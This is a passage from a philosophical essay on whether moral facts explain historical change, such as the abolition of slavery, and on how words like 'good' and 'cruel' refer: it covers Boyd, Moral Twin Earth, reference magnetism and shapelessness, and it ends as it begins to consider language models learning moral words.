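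Blake (2012), in a book review titled *The Arc of the Moral Universe and Other Essays by Joshua Cohen*, explains that the third step involves two kinds of resistance. Slaves themselves made slavery costly to maintain, and other people came to oppose it on moral grounds. The costs were especially clear in wartime, when part of a slave society's population wanted the enemy to win. During the American Civil War, several hundred thousand slaves fled to the Union side, and about 180,000 black soldiers, most of them former slaves, fought for it.

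### What the history supports

But slavery was not failing on its own. One essay in The New York Review of Books reports that revolts did not appreciably slow the growth of the plantation system. Some people in Britain and its colonies had found slavery repugnant since the seventeenth century, but for a long time this feeling was too weak to lead to political action. Another essay in The New York Review of Books adds that slavery in the Americas was very profitable and that abolition generally went against economic self-interest. The historian Seymour Drescher called Britain's decision to end its slave trade "econocide". These facts count against the idea that slaves' resistance made slavery unprofitable. They fit the other half of Cohen's third step better, because moral opposition could explain why a country gave up a profitable trade.

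Timing is a more serious problem, because slavery had been unjust all along. Suppose that its injustice gave each slave society a constant 0.1% chance per year of abolishing it. Abolitions would then be scattered over many centuries, and only about one in ten of the remaining slave societies would abolish slavery in any 111-year period. Yet abolition spread through almost all of the Americas in the 111 years between Vermont's constitution of 1777 and Brazil's law of 1888. Something other than the injustice of slavery must have changed to make abolition far more likely.

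Moral arguments against slavery were also old. Crooked Timber's *How moral revolutions happen they had a nightmare* (2013) quotes Kwame Anthony Appiah's study of the end of duelling, footbinding and Atlantic slavery. Appiah found that people had known good arguments against each practice long before it ended, and that what changed had more to do with honour than with the arguments.

Cohen can accept all this, since the claim is only that injustice limited slavery's ability to survive, and something else may explain why it ended when it did. But this makes the prediction weak. Blake doubts that we can infer much about an institution's chances of survival from its injustice, and cites economic inequality in the United States, which Blake considers unjust but many Americans still support.

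Blake also questions what ended. After federal troops withdrew from the American South in the 1870s, many of slavery's worst features returned under Jim Crow segregation. Someone who predicted in 1850 that injustice would bring down legal slavery would have been right within fifteen years, but they would have been wrong to expect that black Southerners would soon be free of forced labour and racial terror, which continued for generations.

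### Leiter's objection

Leiter (2001), in *Moral Facts and Best Explanations*, doubts that the injustice of slavery explains why it ended. Slaves resisted because slavery conflicted with their interests, and we can describe those interests without moral words, as what people would want under suitable conditions. The abolitionists acted because they believed that slavery was wrong, and they would have acted the same way even if the belief had been false. Both explanations seem complete without the claim that slavery really was unjust.

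Leiter thinks a good explanation should account for many different kinds of fact with few special assumptions. Moral facts are an extra assumption, so they are worth adding only if they explain something that we couldn't explain without them. Historians seem not to need moral facts. Leiter lists the usual explanations of why segregation ended: black Southerners moved north and gained electoral influence, black veterans were angry at being denied veterans' benefits, and segregation embarrassed the United States during the Cold War. Leiter allows that one historian's account of the end of slavery may be an exception, but is unsure whether it depends on slavery being wrong or only on people believing it was.

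"Unjustly" seems to summarise how the government treated the veterans and what they thought of that treatment. Someone could object that they were angry because the government had treated them unjustly, but the word adds no cause beyond those two.

Cohen's fourth step may provide an answer. Slavery conflicted with the interests of slaves, but abolition conflicted with the interests of slaveholders, who fought a war to prevent it. If only conflicting interests matter, the two cases look alike. Calling slavery unjust adds that the slaves had a claim which other people had good reason to accept, and this might help to explain why so many people who had never been slaves took their side.

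*The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) describes a case that shows how this could happen. In 1835 William Henry Brisbane, a slaveholder and Baptist minister in South Carolina, read a textbook's argument that slavery violated slaves' right to liberty. The argument shook him, and he could not refute it without giving up republican principles. Leiter could reply that Brisbane was moved by his belief that the argument was good. For injustice itself to make a difference, sound moral arguments would have to persuade people more often than unsound ones do. That may be true in the long run, but proslavery arguments persuaded most of Brisbane's neighbours for decades.

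Events could show that some of the beliefs that supported slavery were false. Anderson discusses emancipation as an experiment, and many planters predicted that freed people would not work unless forced to. In Jamaica, sugar production fell sharply after emancipation, partly because many freed people left the plantations to farm their own plots. The planters were right that sugar production would fall, but wrong that freed people would be idle. Whether emancipation had succeeded depended on how much one valued cheap sugar compared with people's freedom to leave the plantations.

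### A test that temperature also fails

Leiter cites a principle from the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, that a fully adequate explanation of an event could have served to predict it. This suggests a way to test whether "unjust" explains anything. Let *N* be all the non-moral facts about a society, including what its slaves suffer, what they want, how many weapons each side has and what everyone believes. Let *E* be the abolition of slavery within fifty years. If the moral term adds no predictive information, then

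*P*(*E* | *N*, unjust) = *P*(*E* | *N*)

and *N* is said to "screen off" injustice from abolition.

The equation is true if moral facts supervene on non-moral ones, as both Cohen and Sturgeon would accept. Anyone who knew everything in *N*, and could work out what followed from it, would already know whether slavery was unjust. *Just No Damned Good* makes the same point without the mathematics, arguing that whenever a moral property is supposed to explain something, the state of affairs it supervenes on explains it equally well.

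But this doesn't show that "unjust" is useless, because temperature fails the same test. Let *X* be the position and velocity of every molecule in a flask of hot water, and *T* its temperature. Since *T* can be calculated from *X*,

*P*(glass cracks | *X*, *T*) = *P*(glass cracks | *X*)

The equation would still hold if *T* were any other quantity calculated from *X*, such as whether the number of molecules is odd, so satisfying it doesn't show that a concept is useful. Temperature was the model case of a natural concept because, for many predictions, someone who knows *T* doesn't need the rest of *X*.

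Sinclair (2011), in *The Explanationist Argument For Moral Realism*, explains why a summary can even be more informative in one respect. If a flask cracks at 100°C, we can learn from a list of its molecules which ones broke the glass, but we can learn from the temperature that it would have cracked even if different molecules had been moving fastest. The philosopher David Brink makes a similar claim about apartheid South Africa. Slightly different racist laws would also have led to protest and instability, so it is better to cite what all these sets of laws have in common than to list the ones that were in force.

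Sinclair quotes Brink as saying that the laws have injustice in common, but notes that Brink's own term was "racial oppression". That thick term describes what was happening in South Africa much more fully. Brink's argument gives us a reason to prefer a general description to a long list of laws, but it doesn't show that the description has to be a thin moral one.

### A fairer comparison

A fairer test would compare "unjust" with other short descriptions rather than with a complete list of facts. A researcher could describe a few hundred past institutions as they stood on a given date, leaving out their names and what later happened to them. One group of raters would score how unjust each institution was. Other groups would score how much suffering it caused, how far it depended on force, or how much the people under it hated it. The researcher would then see which scores best predicted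 whether an institution survived another fifty years.

The study would be hard to do well. Raters would recognise famous cases, and abolition in one country encouraged it in others, so the cases would not be independent. Raters would also need a standard of injustice. In *How Moral Facts Cause Moral Progress*, Luco (2019) identifies moral facts with facts about what impartially promotes well-being among people in a social dilemma, where each person's self-interest works against everyone's good. This standard is definite enough to test, but a rater who thinks justice is mainly about rights would give different scores.

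Suppose the study found that the best predictor of revolts and reforms was a version of "unjust" that ignored wrongs to people who were too few or too weak to resist. Few of us would conclude that mistreating them is not unjust. We would keep our current concept even though it predicted less well. A physicist who found a better predictor than temperature would have no such reason to keep temperature. So even if injustice helps to predict revolts and reforms, people don't seem to revise the word mainly to improve those predictions. This matters for theories such as Richard Boyd's, on which a moral word refers to whatever regulates its use.

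### Injustice and the belief in it

Cohen says that the argument concerns the effects of slavery's injustice, not just the effects of people thinking it wrong. Ordinary people also seem to distinguish the two. Lewry and Lombrozo, in *Ethical Explanations*, asked 220 Americans to rate explanations of social changes, such as the end of slavery, from 1 (poor) to 7 (good). Explanations that cited only the wrongness of the old practice averaged 3.90, compared with 2.69 for circular ones. Explanations that cited social and historical facts were rated highest. People who believed in objective moral truths gave higher ratings to "because slavery is morally wrong", but not to "because people came to believe owning slaves was morally wrong". The study measured which explanations people accept, so it doesn't establish whether those explanations are correct.

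The belief that something is unjust can help to predict behaviour. The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago in 1984, and 804 of them again a year later, about how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding, littering and shoplifting. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), Tyler reports that people who saw the police and courts as legitimate were more likely to say they obeyed the law, even after allowing for how likely they thought they were to be caught. Their views of legitimacy depended more on whether they thought the procedures were fair than on whether they got the result they wanted.

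Tyler relied on people's own reports. In 2017 the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep argued that such research had not established that fair treatment causes people to obey the law. But even if Tyler is right, a police chief could use these findings without a view about what is fair, because the chief only needs to know what residents consider fair and how they act on it.

People's judgments of fairness can also change when the decision does not. In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, some students could give their opinion about a work target only after the experimenter had set it. They still thought the procedure fairer than students who had no say did. They may have been right, if being heard is valuable in itself. But an authority could also use this effect to gain obedience without giving anyone real influence.

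A made-up example shows how injustice and belief in it might be related. Suppose 100 regimes each deny some group something it badly wants. Fifty are unjust, and the rest have good reasons, such as the need to quarantine people during an epidemic. Outsiders condemn 40 of the unjust regimes and 10 of the rest. Condemned regimes have a 70% chance of falling within fifty years, and uncondemned regimes have a 20% chance.

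| | Condemned by outsiders | Not condemned | Expected to fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 unjust regimes | 40 | 10 | 30 (60%) |
| 50 other regimes | 10 | 40 | 15 (30%) |

Someone who knows only which regimes are unjust can predict fairly well which will collapse. Once they also know which regimes outsiders condemn, knowing which are unjust doesn't improve their predictions, because the chances of collapse are 70% and 20% in both rows. This doesn't show that the belief alone explains the collapse, as Leiter might conclude. Once we know that there is smoke in a kitchen, learning that there is a fire doesn't help us predict whether the smoke alarm will go off, but the fire is still the reason it does. Sinclair argues similarly about morality that if injustice helps explain why people perceive it, then it is part of the explanation too.

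The disagreement is therefore about why outsiders condemn 40 of the unjust regimes and only 10 of the others. Cohen would say they are partly responding to the injustice. Harman would say they are responding to suffering and coercion as their upbringing taught them to, and nothing in the table shows who is right. History gives Harman some support, since few free people condemned slavery for most of the thousands of years it existed, even though it is one of the clearest cases of injustice.

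## What "good" refers to among people with different standards

In 1850 an abolitionist and a slaveholder could apply the word "unjust" to very different things. To say that one of them was mistaken, rather than that they spoke slightly different languages, we have to assume that both were talking about the same property. Some philosophers think they could have been, because a word refers to whatever causally regulates its use, even if its users have false beliefs about that thing. If this is true of "good" and "unjust" as well as "water", events might correct a whole community's use of an evaluative word.

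### How causes could fix what "water" refers to

People talked about water for thousands of years before anyone knew chemistry, and many of their beliefs about it were false. In the 1970s the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam explained how they could still have been talking about H2O. Speakers had drunk H2O, washed in it and pointed to it when they taught children the word. Because of these causal links, "water" referred to H2O even though nobody could have described it correctly.

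Putnam supported this causal theory of reference with a thought experiment, summarised in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* (Väyrynen, 2018). Twin Earth is exactly like Earth, except that the liquid in its lakes, taps and bodies is a different chemical, XYZ. It looks and tastes like water, and the inhabitants call it "water". Putnam argued that their word refers to XYZ and ours to H2O. If a visitor from Earth says that a glass of XYZ contains no water and an inhabitant says that it does, both are right. They aren't disagreeing, just as two people aren't disagreeing when one says "I'm hungry" and the other says "I'm not".

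This theory suits the convergence argument because the substance that fixes the reference can also expose mistakes. A visitor who mistakes XYZ for H2O will wrongly expect an electric current to split it into hydrogen and oxygen.

### Boyd's cluster of human goods

Boyd (1988), in *How to Be a Moral Realist*, applies the causal theory to moral words. Boyd holds that moral statements are true or false largely independently of what we think, and that ordinary moral reasoning is a fairly reliable way to find out which. But people's ideas of goodness differ profoundly, so Boyd has to explain why each isn't about a different property. The explanation relies on a definition of reference under which, roughly, a term refers to a property if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the term approximately true of that property.

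Boyd proposes that "good" refers to a cluster of things that satisfy human needs. *The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument* (2024) lists love, friendship, health, control over one's own life, physical recreation, and the enjoyment of art and ideas. Boyd calls the cluster "homeostatic" because its members tend to sustain each other. For example, friends look after us when we are ill, and healthy people find it easier to see their friends. Boyd thinks certain attitudes and institutions, such as democracy, also help to hold the cluster together.

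On Boyd's account, the need to predict constrains "good." If the goods in his cluster support each other, we should expect someone who loses all their friends to become less healthy. If psychologists found that friendship usually ruined people's health, Boyd would have to revise the cluster or give it up.

However, this constraint can't explain why the cluster is good. Poverty, illness and loneliness also reinforce each other, so "misery" names a cluster that is at least as useful for prediction. In a society of feuding clans, courage, loyalty and readiness for revenge might support each other too. Someone who knew only how well these clusters held together could not tell which people should pursue.

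### The missionary and Moral Twin Earth

In 1952, the philosopher R. M. Hare described a difficulty for theories like Boyd's. In his example, a missionary lands on an island of cannibals whose most general word of praise is "good". The missionary applies it to people who are meek and gentle, while the islanders apply it to those who are bold and collect more scalps than average. The islanders find the missionary's choices odd, but they understand that the missionary is praising the meek. Hare points out that this would be impossible if "good" were like "red". If the islanders called nothing red that we call red, we would conclude that their word meant something else.

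In 1991 Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons used this kind of case to argue against Boyd. They called the argument Moral Twin Earth.

1. The people of Moral Twin Earth use "good" and "right" as we do to guide action. They are normally disposed to do what they call right, treat it as especially important when they decide what to do, and feel guilty when they fail.
2. On Earth, let us suppose, one property regulates the use of these words, namely producing the most happiness overall.
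3. On Moral Twin Earth a different property regulates them, namely following a principle that one could will everyone to follow, as Immanuel Kant required.
4. If the causal theory is true of moral words, "good" refers to different properties on the two planets. Someone from Earth who calls it good to kill one person to save five, and a twin who denies this, could then both be right.
5. But the two seem to disagree.
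6. So the causal theory is not true of moral words.

The example reverses the case of "water". Two communities can use "water" alike in daily life, and their words will still differ in meaning if different substances regulate them. But if another community uses a word to guide action as we use "good", we translate it as "good" even if its members apply it to very different things. The evaluative role stays fixed while the extension varies. (Or perhaps only the speakers' opinions about the extension vary, and one community is misapplying the word. Most of the replies to Horgan and Timmons try to show how that could be so.)

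The two communities can agree on all their predictions. The twin who refuses to kill one person knows that five others will die. Sayre-McCord (1997), in *'Good' On Twin Earth*, notes that such cases also occur on Earth. Some people judge whether an institution is just by whether it promotes overall happiness, others by whether it distributes goods equally, and others by whether it satisfies John Rawls's principles. We usually take them to hold competing views about justice, rather than to be talking about three different things.

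### Whether the two communities would converge

Väyrynen replies that Horgan and Timmons overlook part of Boyd's definition. The property that "good" refers to must influence how people use the word, and that influence must tend to make their beliefs about the property more accurate. Väyrynen calls this second requirement the epistemic condition.

Suppose both communities consider the same 1,000 possible acts. Of these, 700 have both the happiness property and the Kantian one, 100 have only the first, 50 have only the second, and 150 have neither. The communities agree about 850 acts. Earth's use of "good" fits the happiness property perfectly, but it also fits the Kantian property for 85% of the acts, so it might count as approximately true of both.

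Which property people on Earth refer to by "good" depends on how their use of the word develops. Suppose that, after centuries of careful reasoning, they stop calling 90 of the 100 happiness-only acts good and start calling 45 of the 50 Kantian-only acts good. Their use then fits the Kantian property in 985 cases and the happiness property in 865. By Boyd's definition, they were probably talking about the Kantian property all along and had been mistaken about it.

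If the two communities converge like this, the causal theory implies that both use "good" to refer to the same thing, so their initial disagreement is real, as Horgan and Timmons say it should be. Boyd interprets past disputes about slavery and the divine right of kings this way, and holds that self-interest and prejudice delayed agreement.

If instead the communities never converge, even without bias or bad luck, then according to moral realism at most one of them is getting closer to the truth about goodness. Väyrynen argues that the other community must differ in at least one of three ways: "good" plays a different role there, its members started with many more false beliefs, or they reason by less reliable methods. Väyrynen thinks that in each case it is no longer obvious that the two communities mean the same thing by "good".

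This reply works best for communities that already agree about most cases. Golub, in *Normative reference as a normative question*, considers a community whose morality is about preserving personal honour and eliminating impurity. Its moral words have the same role as ours, but its judgements differ radically. On Boyd's theory, its members probably don't refer to goodness. Golub has a strong intuition that they do and that we disagree with them, but admits this won't persuade someone who doesn't share it.

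The epistemic condition depends only partly on prediction. In physics, successful predictions are evidence that our beliefs about a property are becoming more accurate. Events can also correct factual beliefs that support moral ones, such as the slaveholders' belief that slaves were content. But the two communities in the example may already agree about all the facts. If people on Earth change their minds about the remaining 150 acts, they will do so because a moral argument convinces them. People on both planets would need a further reason to think such arguments lead towards the truth.

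According to Golub, Boyd argued in 2003 that extraterrestrial linguists with no moral commitments could discover what "good" refers to. They would look for the property that best explains what people achieve by using the word, including successful predictions and practical achievements. Golub objects that the linguists can't identify practical achievements without deciding which goals are worth achieving. For example, they would have to decide whether a clan that uses "good" to keep its honour intact for 300 years has achieved something. The linguists could accept each community's own view of what it has achieved, but then "good" would refer to different things in different communities, which Boyd wanted to avoid.

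### Whether our intuitions are evidence

The argument from Moral Twin Earth depends on our sense that the two communities disagree. Dowell (2014), in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, argues that this sense is no evidence about what moral words mean. Putnam asked people whether XYZ was water, which is a word they knew, whereas Horgan and Timmons ask whether a word in an imaginary language means the same as one of ours. An English speaker can use "elm" competently without being able to say which word of an unknown language correctly translates it.

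Dowell adds that children learn moral words very early. The average child knows about 60,000 words by the end of high school, and has learned many of them from a single encounter. A small child who can use "wrong" surely lacks the skills of a linguist translating an unfamiliar language.

As an alternative, Dowell suggests adapting a theory by the philosopher Ruth Millikan, on which a word means what it does because of what has kept it in use. Beavers slap the water with their tails, and other beavers take cover. Most slaps are false alarms, but the habit survives because of the occasions when there was danger, so the slap means danger. Similarly, a blind child may recognise water by its taste and feel, while a sighted child recognises it by looking. They can talk to each other about water because H2O causes both sets of signs. (Millikan doesn't apply this account to moral words. Dowell's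 point is that those who think moral words describe the world could do so.)

The constraint here is close to the redundancy condition that makes temperature a natural concept. When people who use different methods keep agreeing, something all the methods detect probably explains the agreement. People who think about happiness and people who think about universal principles also agree about many acts, but their agreement may come from shared needs, a similar upbringing, or the trouble that comes from disagreeing with neighbours, as in the village that used "greedy". Millikan herself notes that agreement with others is often the only check speakers have on their use of a word. This account therefore allows predictive pressure on "good" but does not require it.

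In *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, Horgan and Timmons defend the intuitions against a different debunking attempt by Jorn Sonderholm. Other philosophers accept that the two communities disagree but deny that "good" must therefore refer to the same thing in both. In 2013 David Plunkett and Tim Sundell argued that people can disagree about how to use a word without meaning the same thing by it. In *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002), Merli proposes that moral judgements describe natural properties, but that the last "ought" before action expresses an attitude. People on the two planets would then describe different properties when they call an act "right", and their conflict would be about what to do.

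Merli's proposal protects Boyd's theory of "right", but it implies that causes can't give the final "ought" a referent. This "ought", the thinnest evaluative term, concerns what to do. An error signal from the world might therefore correct what we call right, but it couldn't correct our judgment about whether to do it.

### Cases with only one person

Dowell's objection concerns comparisons between languages, so some philosophers have designed cases without them. In Sinhababu's *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases* (2018), an astronaut wakes up with a headache after a crash. An alien nurse explains that the astronaut comes from one of two similar planets, and asks whether it would be wrong to push a man off a bridge to stop a trolley that will otherwise kill five people. The astronaut says yes. The nurse then reports that the spaceship came from the planet where total happiness has regulated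 the use of moral words for millennia and nearly everyone approves of pushing the man, and that the astronaut's contrary opinion probably results from brain damage.

Sinhababu thinks the astronaut should not conclude that pushing the man is right, but "water" works differently. If the astronaut had said that water was H2O, and then learned that XYZ had regulated the word at home, it would be reasonable to accept that water was XYZ. The same goes for names. If the astronaut remembers a friend called Ben as short, but learns that everyone at home used "Ben" for a tall man, the astronaut should accept that Ben is tall.

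Utilitarians may feel less sure about the man on the bridge, so Sinhababu suggests for them a planet where the property that regulates "right" leads people to apply the word to killing strangers. Because the astronaut has a head injury, it seems he should give some weight to millennia of careful debate at home. But an equally careful debate on the other planet reached the opposite conclusion, and he should give it as much weight, since he has no reason to prefer a debate merely because it happened at home.

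Sinhababu also imagines someone who hopes that sexism, racism and contempt for the poor will disappear, but comes to fear that they have always been the strongest influences on moral language and always will be. If "right" refers to whatever regulates its use in the long run, these prejudices would then be right. Boyd could reply that prejudice distorts moral beliefs rather than making them more accurate. But we already need some idea of what is right to classify prejudice as the distortion and equality as the improvement. Failed predictions could expose false claims about the abilities of women or of other races, but not the error of someone who admits the facts and says that some people's interests count for less.

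*The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument* starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher Paul Boghossian, in which a man called Peter is moved from Earth to Twin Earth without noticing. The causal theory implies that after some years Peter has two concepts that he calls "water". He remembers water in a lake on Earth, sees "water" in a lake on Twin Earth, and infers that both lakes contain the same thing. The inference is a fallacy because the word changes its meaning partway through, but Peter can't discover this by thinking, however carefully.

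The normative version replaces Peter with Simon, who moves between planets where different properties regulate "ought". Suppose he remembers that he ought to have kept a promise on Earth, sees that he ought to keep one now, and concludes that the same "ought" applies in both cases. If the causal theory applies to "ought", he makes the same mistake as Peter. This is harder to believe, I think because of what each man could find out. A chemist could show Peter that the lakes contain different liquids, and Peter would then have a reason to use two words. If a historian showed Simon that different properties had regulated "ought" on the two planets, Simon might reasonably reply that he had only ever wanted to know what to do.

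### Kinds that matter to morality

Sayre-McCord keeps the causal theory but changes the kinds it relies on. Any two samples of liquid have many things in common. Both may be drinkable, or both may have come out of a bucket. We let chemists decide which similarity matters for "water" because we want the word to refer to kinds that explain how things behave. We rely on moral theory rather than science to decide which similarity matters for "good", so Sayre-McCord proposes that the word refers to a moral kind, which is whatever the best moral theory would group together.

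On this view, people on Moral Twin Earth refer to goodness if things that really are good regulate their use of the word in the right way, even if a scientist would see little in common between those things and the ones we call good. They may still be badly wrong about what goodness is. But suppose a community applies "justice" only to whatever follows its existing rules, and those rules are not even roughly just. Sayre-McCord thinks its members are talking about social approval rather than justice, even though they use the word to guide action.

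This constraint is not predictive, nor does Sayre-McCord intend it to be, but it does allow for mistakes. Jeremy Bentham called talk of rights "nonsense upon stilts", and if the best moral theory had no place for rights, the word "rights" would refer to nothing, like "phlogiston", the name chemists once gave to a substance they thought burning things released. Chemists gave up phlogiston because of experimental results, whereas Bentham's opponents would have to be persuaded by moral argument, much as Hedden's coins might persuade someone to give up a definition of fairness.

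David Brink takes a similar approach. He holds that people who call an act right intend to pick out whatever makes acts justifiable to other people, and that moral theory has to discover what that is. Golub thinks this allows for the honour community, whose members could have the same intention and be completely wrong about what satisfies it. But Brink doesn't explain what makes their idea of "justifiable" the same as ours, so the original problem arises again for that word. *Against and For Ethical Naturalism* (2022) raises another objection, that Brink's account commits him to anti-realism about truth, which fits badly with moral realism.

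### Properties that attract reference

Causal links may be too coarse to determine what any general word refers to. When a child sees someone share their bread and hears a parent call this "good", the act is generous, makes people happier and follows a family rule. The child's experience is linked to all three properties. Philosophers call this the qua problem, and Suikkanen (2017), in *Non-Naturalism and Reference*, argues that no purely causal theory of moral words can solve it.

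Suikkanen adapts an argument of Putnam's to show that we also can't settle what words refer to by choosing whatever makes most of our beliefs true. We could take "eating meat" to refer to trench coats and "wrong" to being fashionable. If we changed the reference of all our other words to match, every moral sentence that is now true would stay true.

A popular solution is reference magnetism, an idea associated with the philosopher David Lewis. It holds that some properties are more privileged than others, and that a word refers to a privileged property rather than an odd one that fits its use equally well. The standard example of an odd property is "grue". Something is grue if it is green and people examine it before some distant date, or if it is blue and they don't. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but on this view "green" refers to being green because that property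 is more privileged.

In 2016 Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson applied this idea to Moral Twin Earth. If one moral property is sufficiently privileged, "good" can refer to it on both planets, even though it fits how people use the word better on one planet than on the other. We can illustrate this with the 1,000 acts. Suppose each property gets a score for how well it fits a community's use of "good", plus a bonus for how privileged it is, and the word refers to the property with the highest total. The bonuses below are invented, and the last column adds an honour society whose judgements match each of the other two properties only 40% of the time.

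| Property | Bonus | Total on Earth | Total on Moral Twin Earth | Total in the honour society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most happiness | 0.2 | 1.00 + 0.2 = 1.20 | 0.85 + 0.2 = 1.05 | 0.40 + 0.2 = 0.60 |
| Kantian principle | 0.5 | 0.85 + 0.5 = 1.35 | 1.00 + 0.5 = 1.50 | 0.40 + 0.5 = 0.90 |
| Preserving honour | 0.2 | 0.40 + 0.2 = 0.60 | 0.40 + 0.2 = 0.60 | 1.00 + 0.2 = 1.20 |

"Good" refers to the Kantian property on both planets, so people on Earth are wrong about 150 acts. In the honour society, it still refers to preserving honour. It would refer to the Kantian property there only if that property's bonus exceeded honour's by more than 0.6. Magnetism can therefore explain how people with moderately different standards mean the same thing by "good", but for very different standards the privilege has to be strong enough to outweigh most of what speakers say.

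Whether this constraint is predictive depends on what makes a property privileged. For Lewis, privileged properties are the ones that make things genuinely similar and appear in the laws of nature. Someone who expects the next emeralds to be grue will eventually expect blue ones and be wrong, so the privileged colour properties are also the ones that predict successfully. If the same standard applied to "good", the word would refer to whichever candidate property explained the most about what happens. But it isn't clear that the Kantian property explains more than the happiness property, or that we would change our moral views if it did.

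One could instead say that a property is privileged because it is important in ethics. This would give a more believable answer about what "good" refers to, but the constraint would no longer come from the need to predict. Suikkanen argues that non-naturalists, who think that moral properties have no effects, can appeal to magnetism equally well. If he is right, a word could refer to goodness even if no event ever depended on whether something was good.

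### Whether reality favours one set of concepts

In *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017), the philosopher Matti Eklund asks what would follow if none of these replies worked. Suppose another community has a word, "tought", that settles what to do for its members exactly as "ought" does for us, but refers to a different property. It could then be true that we ought to push the man off the bridge and that they tought not to, without anyone being mistaken about the man, the trolley or the meaning of a word.

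Each community can endorse its own concept by its own standard. If we ask which word people ought to use, the answer may well be "ought", but the other community may well conclude that people tought to use "tought". Neither answer settles which community is right. Eklund asks whether reality itself favours one way of valuing and acting over the other, a question that is hard even to state without using one of the two words.

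A jeweller who sorts stones by an odd descriptive concept such as "grue" will one day order the wrong stock, and will then have a reason to sort them differently that doesn't depend on already having the concept "green". The people who use "tought", by contrast, can predict everything we can, so the convergence argument gives us no reason to expect them to adopt "ought" or us to adopt "tought".

Eklund suggests that the best way to avoid this result is to deny that "tought" is possible. If a word's role in deciding what to do were enough to fix its reference, any word with the role of "ought" would refer to the same property as "ought", and one community would be wrong about the man on the bridge. This sameness of reference is called referential stability. Putnam found the opposite for "water", which has the same role on two planets but refers to a different substance on each.

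In one of the more recent attempts to secure referential stability, Golub combines the view that moral properties are natural properties with a form of expressivism, on which moral claims express attitudes such as approval as well as beliefs. On this account, a concept counts as the concept of wrongness because of its role in guiding action and criticism, so the honour community has the same concept as we do. Which property the concept refers to is itself a moral question. If moral reasoning shows that wrongness is, say, the property of causing needless suffering, then the honour community's word refers to that property too, and most of the claims its members make with the word are false.

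Golub's theory accounts for radical disagreement better than Boyd's does, because it doesn't require people to be reliable about what is wrong to talk about it. But it removes the last way in which causes could correct how people use the word. A member of the honour community could accept Golub's whole theory, reason from different moral beliefs, and conclude that our word "wrong" refers to dishonour. On Golub's view at most one of us is right, but we would have to argue about honour and suffering to decide which, if either.

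Even disaster might not settle the argument. Suppose societies devoted to honour always destroyed themselves in feuds within a few generations. Members who wanted their grandchildren to live would have a strong reason to change. But some might have predicted the feuds correctly and still think it better to die out than to live in disgrace. The deaths would not show them that they had misused the word "good".

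## "Cruel" and other moral words in systems trained to predict text

The philosopher John McDowell argued that the acts an evaluative word covers may have nothing in common that an outsider could recognise. If so, an anthropologist who thinks honour is nonsense might collect examples of acts that members of an honour society call "good", look for what they share, and still be unable to predict what the members will say about the next duel.

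Language models offer a partial test of this argument. In the first stage of their training, they learn to predict the next word in large amounts of text, including many examples of how people use "cruel" and "fair". We don't need to assume that the models care about cruelty. If they can still apply the word "cruel" to new cases as we do, perhaps a learner doesn't need to share our concerns to learn how to use it.

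### Whether cruel acts have a common shape

In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) argues that a kind person can reliably tell when a situation calls for kindness, but that no one could write this knowledge down as a set of rules. However carefully the rules were written, applying them mechanically would in some cases seem wrong even to their author.

McDowell supports this with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil learning to add 2 writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, then writes 1004 and 1008, convinced that this continues the series in the same way. The earlier answers didn't rule this out, because any finite list of answers fits more than one continuation. The rest of us write 1002, but McDowell thinks it is a mistake to imagine that a mechanism in our minds guarantees this. We agree because we had similar training and find the same continuations natural.

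In 1981 McDowell applied the argument to evaluative words, in a passage that Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes and criticises. Cruelty, like wrongness, supervenes on an act's other features, but there may be no way to group all cruel acts without using an evaluative word. Philosophers call this the shapelessness thesis. For example, kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, but a doctor who causes pain during a spinal tap is not being cruel. Refusing to share chocolate with a small child may be cruel, unless the aim is to protect the child's teeth. Even then, sharing might be kinder if somebody has just hurt the child's feelings.

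Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, uses the thesis that cruel acts match no non-evaluative category to explain why outsiders would struggle to use "cruel" as insiders do. If the acts did match such a category, an outsider could learn it and copy how insiders use the word without engaging with their evaluations. Roberts finds it implausible that anyone could do this.

If the thesis is true, it is a problem for the view that prediction constrains "cruel" through its descriptive part. A vet could still correct a man who denies that his chained dog suffers, and the correction would matter because cruelty may well require suffering or something like it. But the word would have no descriptive part that determined which acts are cruel, so even someone who always predicted correctly might be unable to tell which acts it applies to.

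### The reply from learning

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied to this line of thought in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), stressing how closely our moral judgements follow descriptive information. We hear that someone broke a promise and think the act was wrong. Then we hear that breaking it saved a life and change our minds, and change them back when we hear that many more people died as a result.

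Their main argument concerns how we learn moral words.

1. People learn "cruel" from a limited number of examples.
2. They then apply it to new cases, and mostly agree with each other.
3. If cruel acts had no descriptive pattern in common, the examples would give no guidance about new cases.
4. So there is a pattern, even if nobody can state it.

They also argue that a word applies to things because of how those things are, so they should be alike in some way. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013) offers a limited defence of shapelessness against this second argument.

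McDowell can accept the first two steps and reject the third. Perhaps the examples have in common simply that they are cruel, and a child learns to see this by coming to care about the people and animals involved. But the child has no sense organ for cruelty and learns about an act through light and sound, so some process in the brain must lead from these inputs to the word. A full description of that process might fill millions of pages and look like a jumble to an outsider who doesn't share our concerns. Jackson, Pettit and Smith could still call it a pattern. McDowell could answer that no outsider would recognise it as a single kind of thing or extend it to new cases. They would still disagree about whether an outsider could use the pattern.

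Väyrynen thinks that much less depends on this than both sides suppose. We can't say what all painful things have in common without using "painful" or a similar word, and philosophers have had notorious trouble defining even "horse" and "red" in other terms. If evaluative words are shapeless in this sense, so are many descriptive ones, and shapelessness gives us no special reason to think that evaluative words are unconnected to the world. Väyrynen also points out that McDowell and Roberts usually discuss how competent insiders apply a word, although insiders can be wrong. An outsider who copied them perfectly would misapply the word whenever they did.

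### A learner with nothing at stake

To predict usage, the model assigns a probability to every word that could come next, and training measures its error against the word the writer used.

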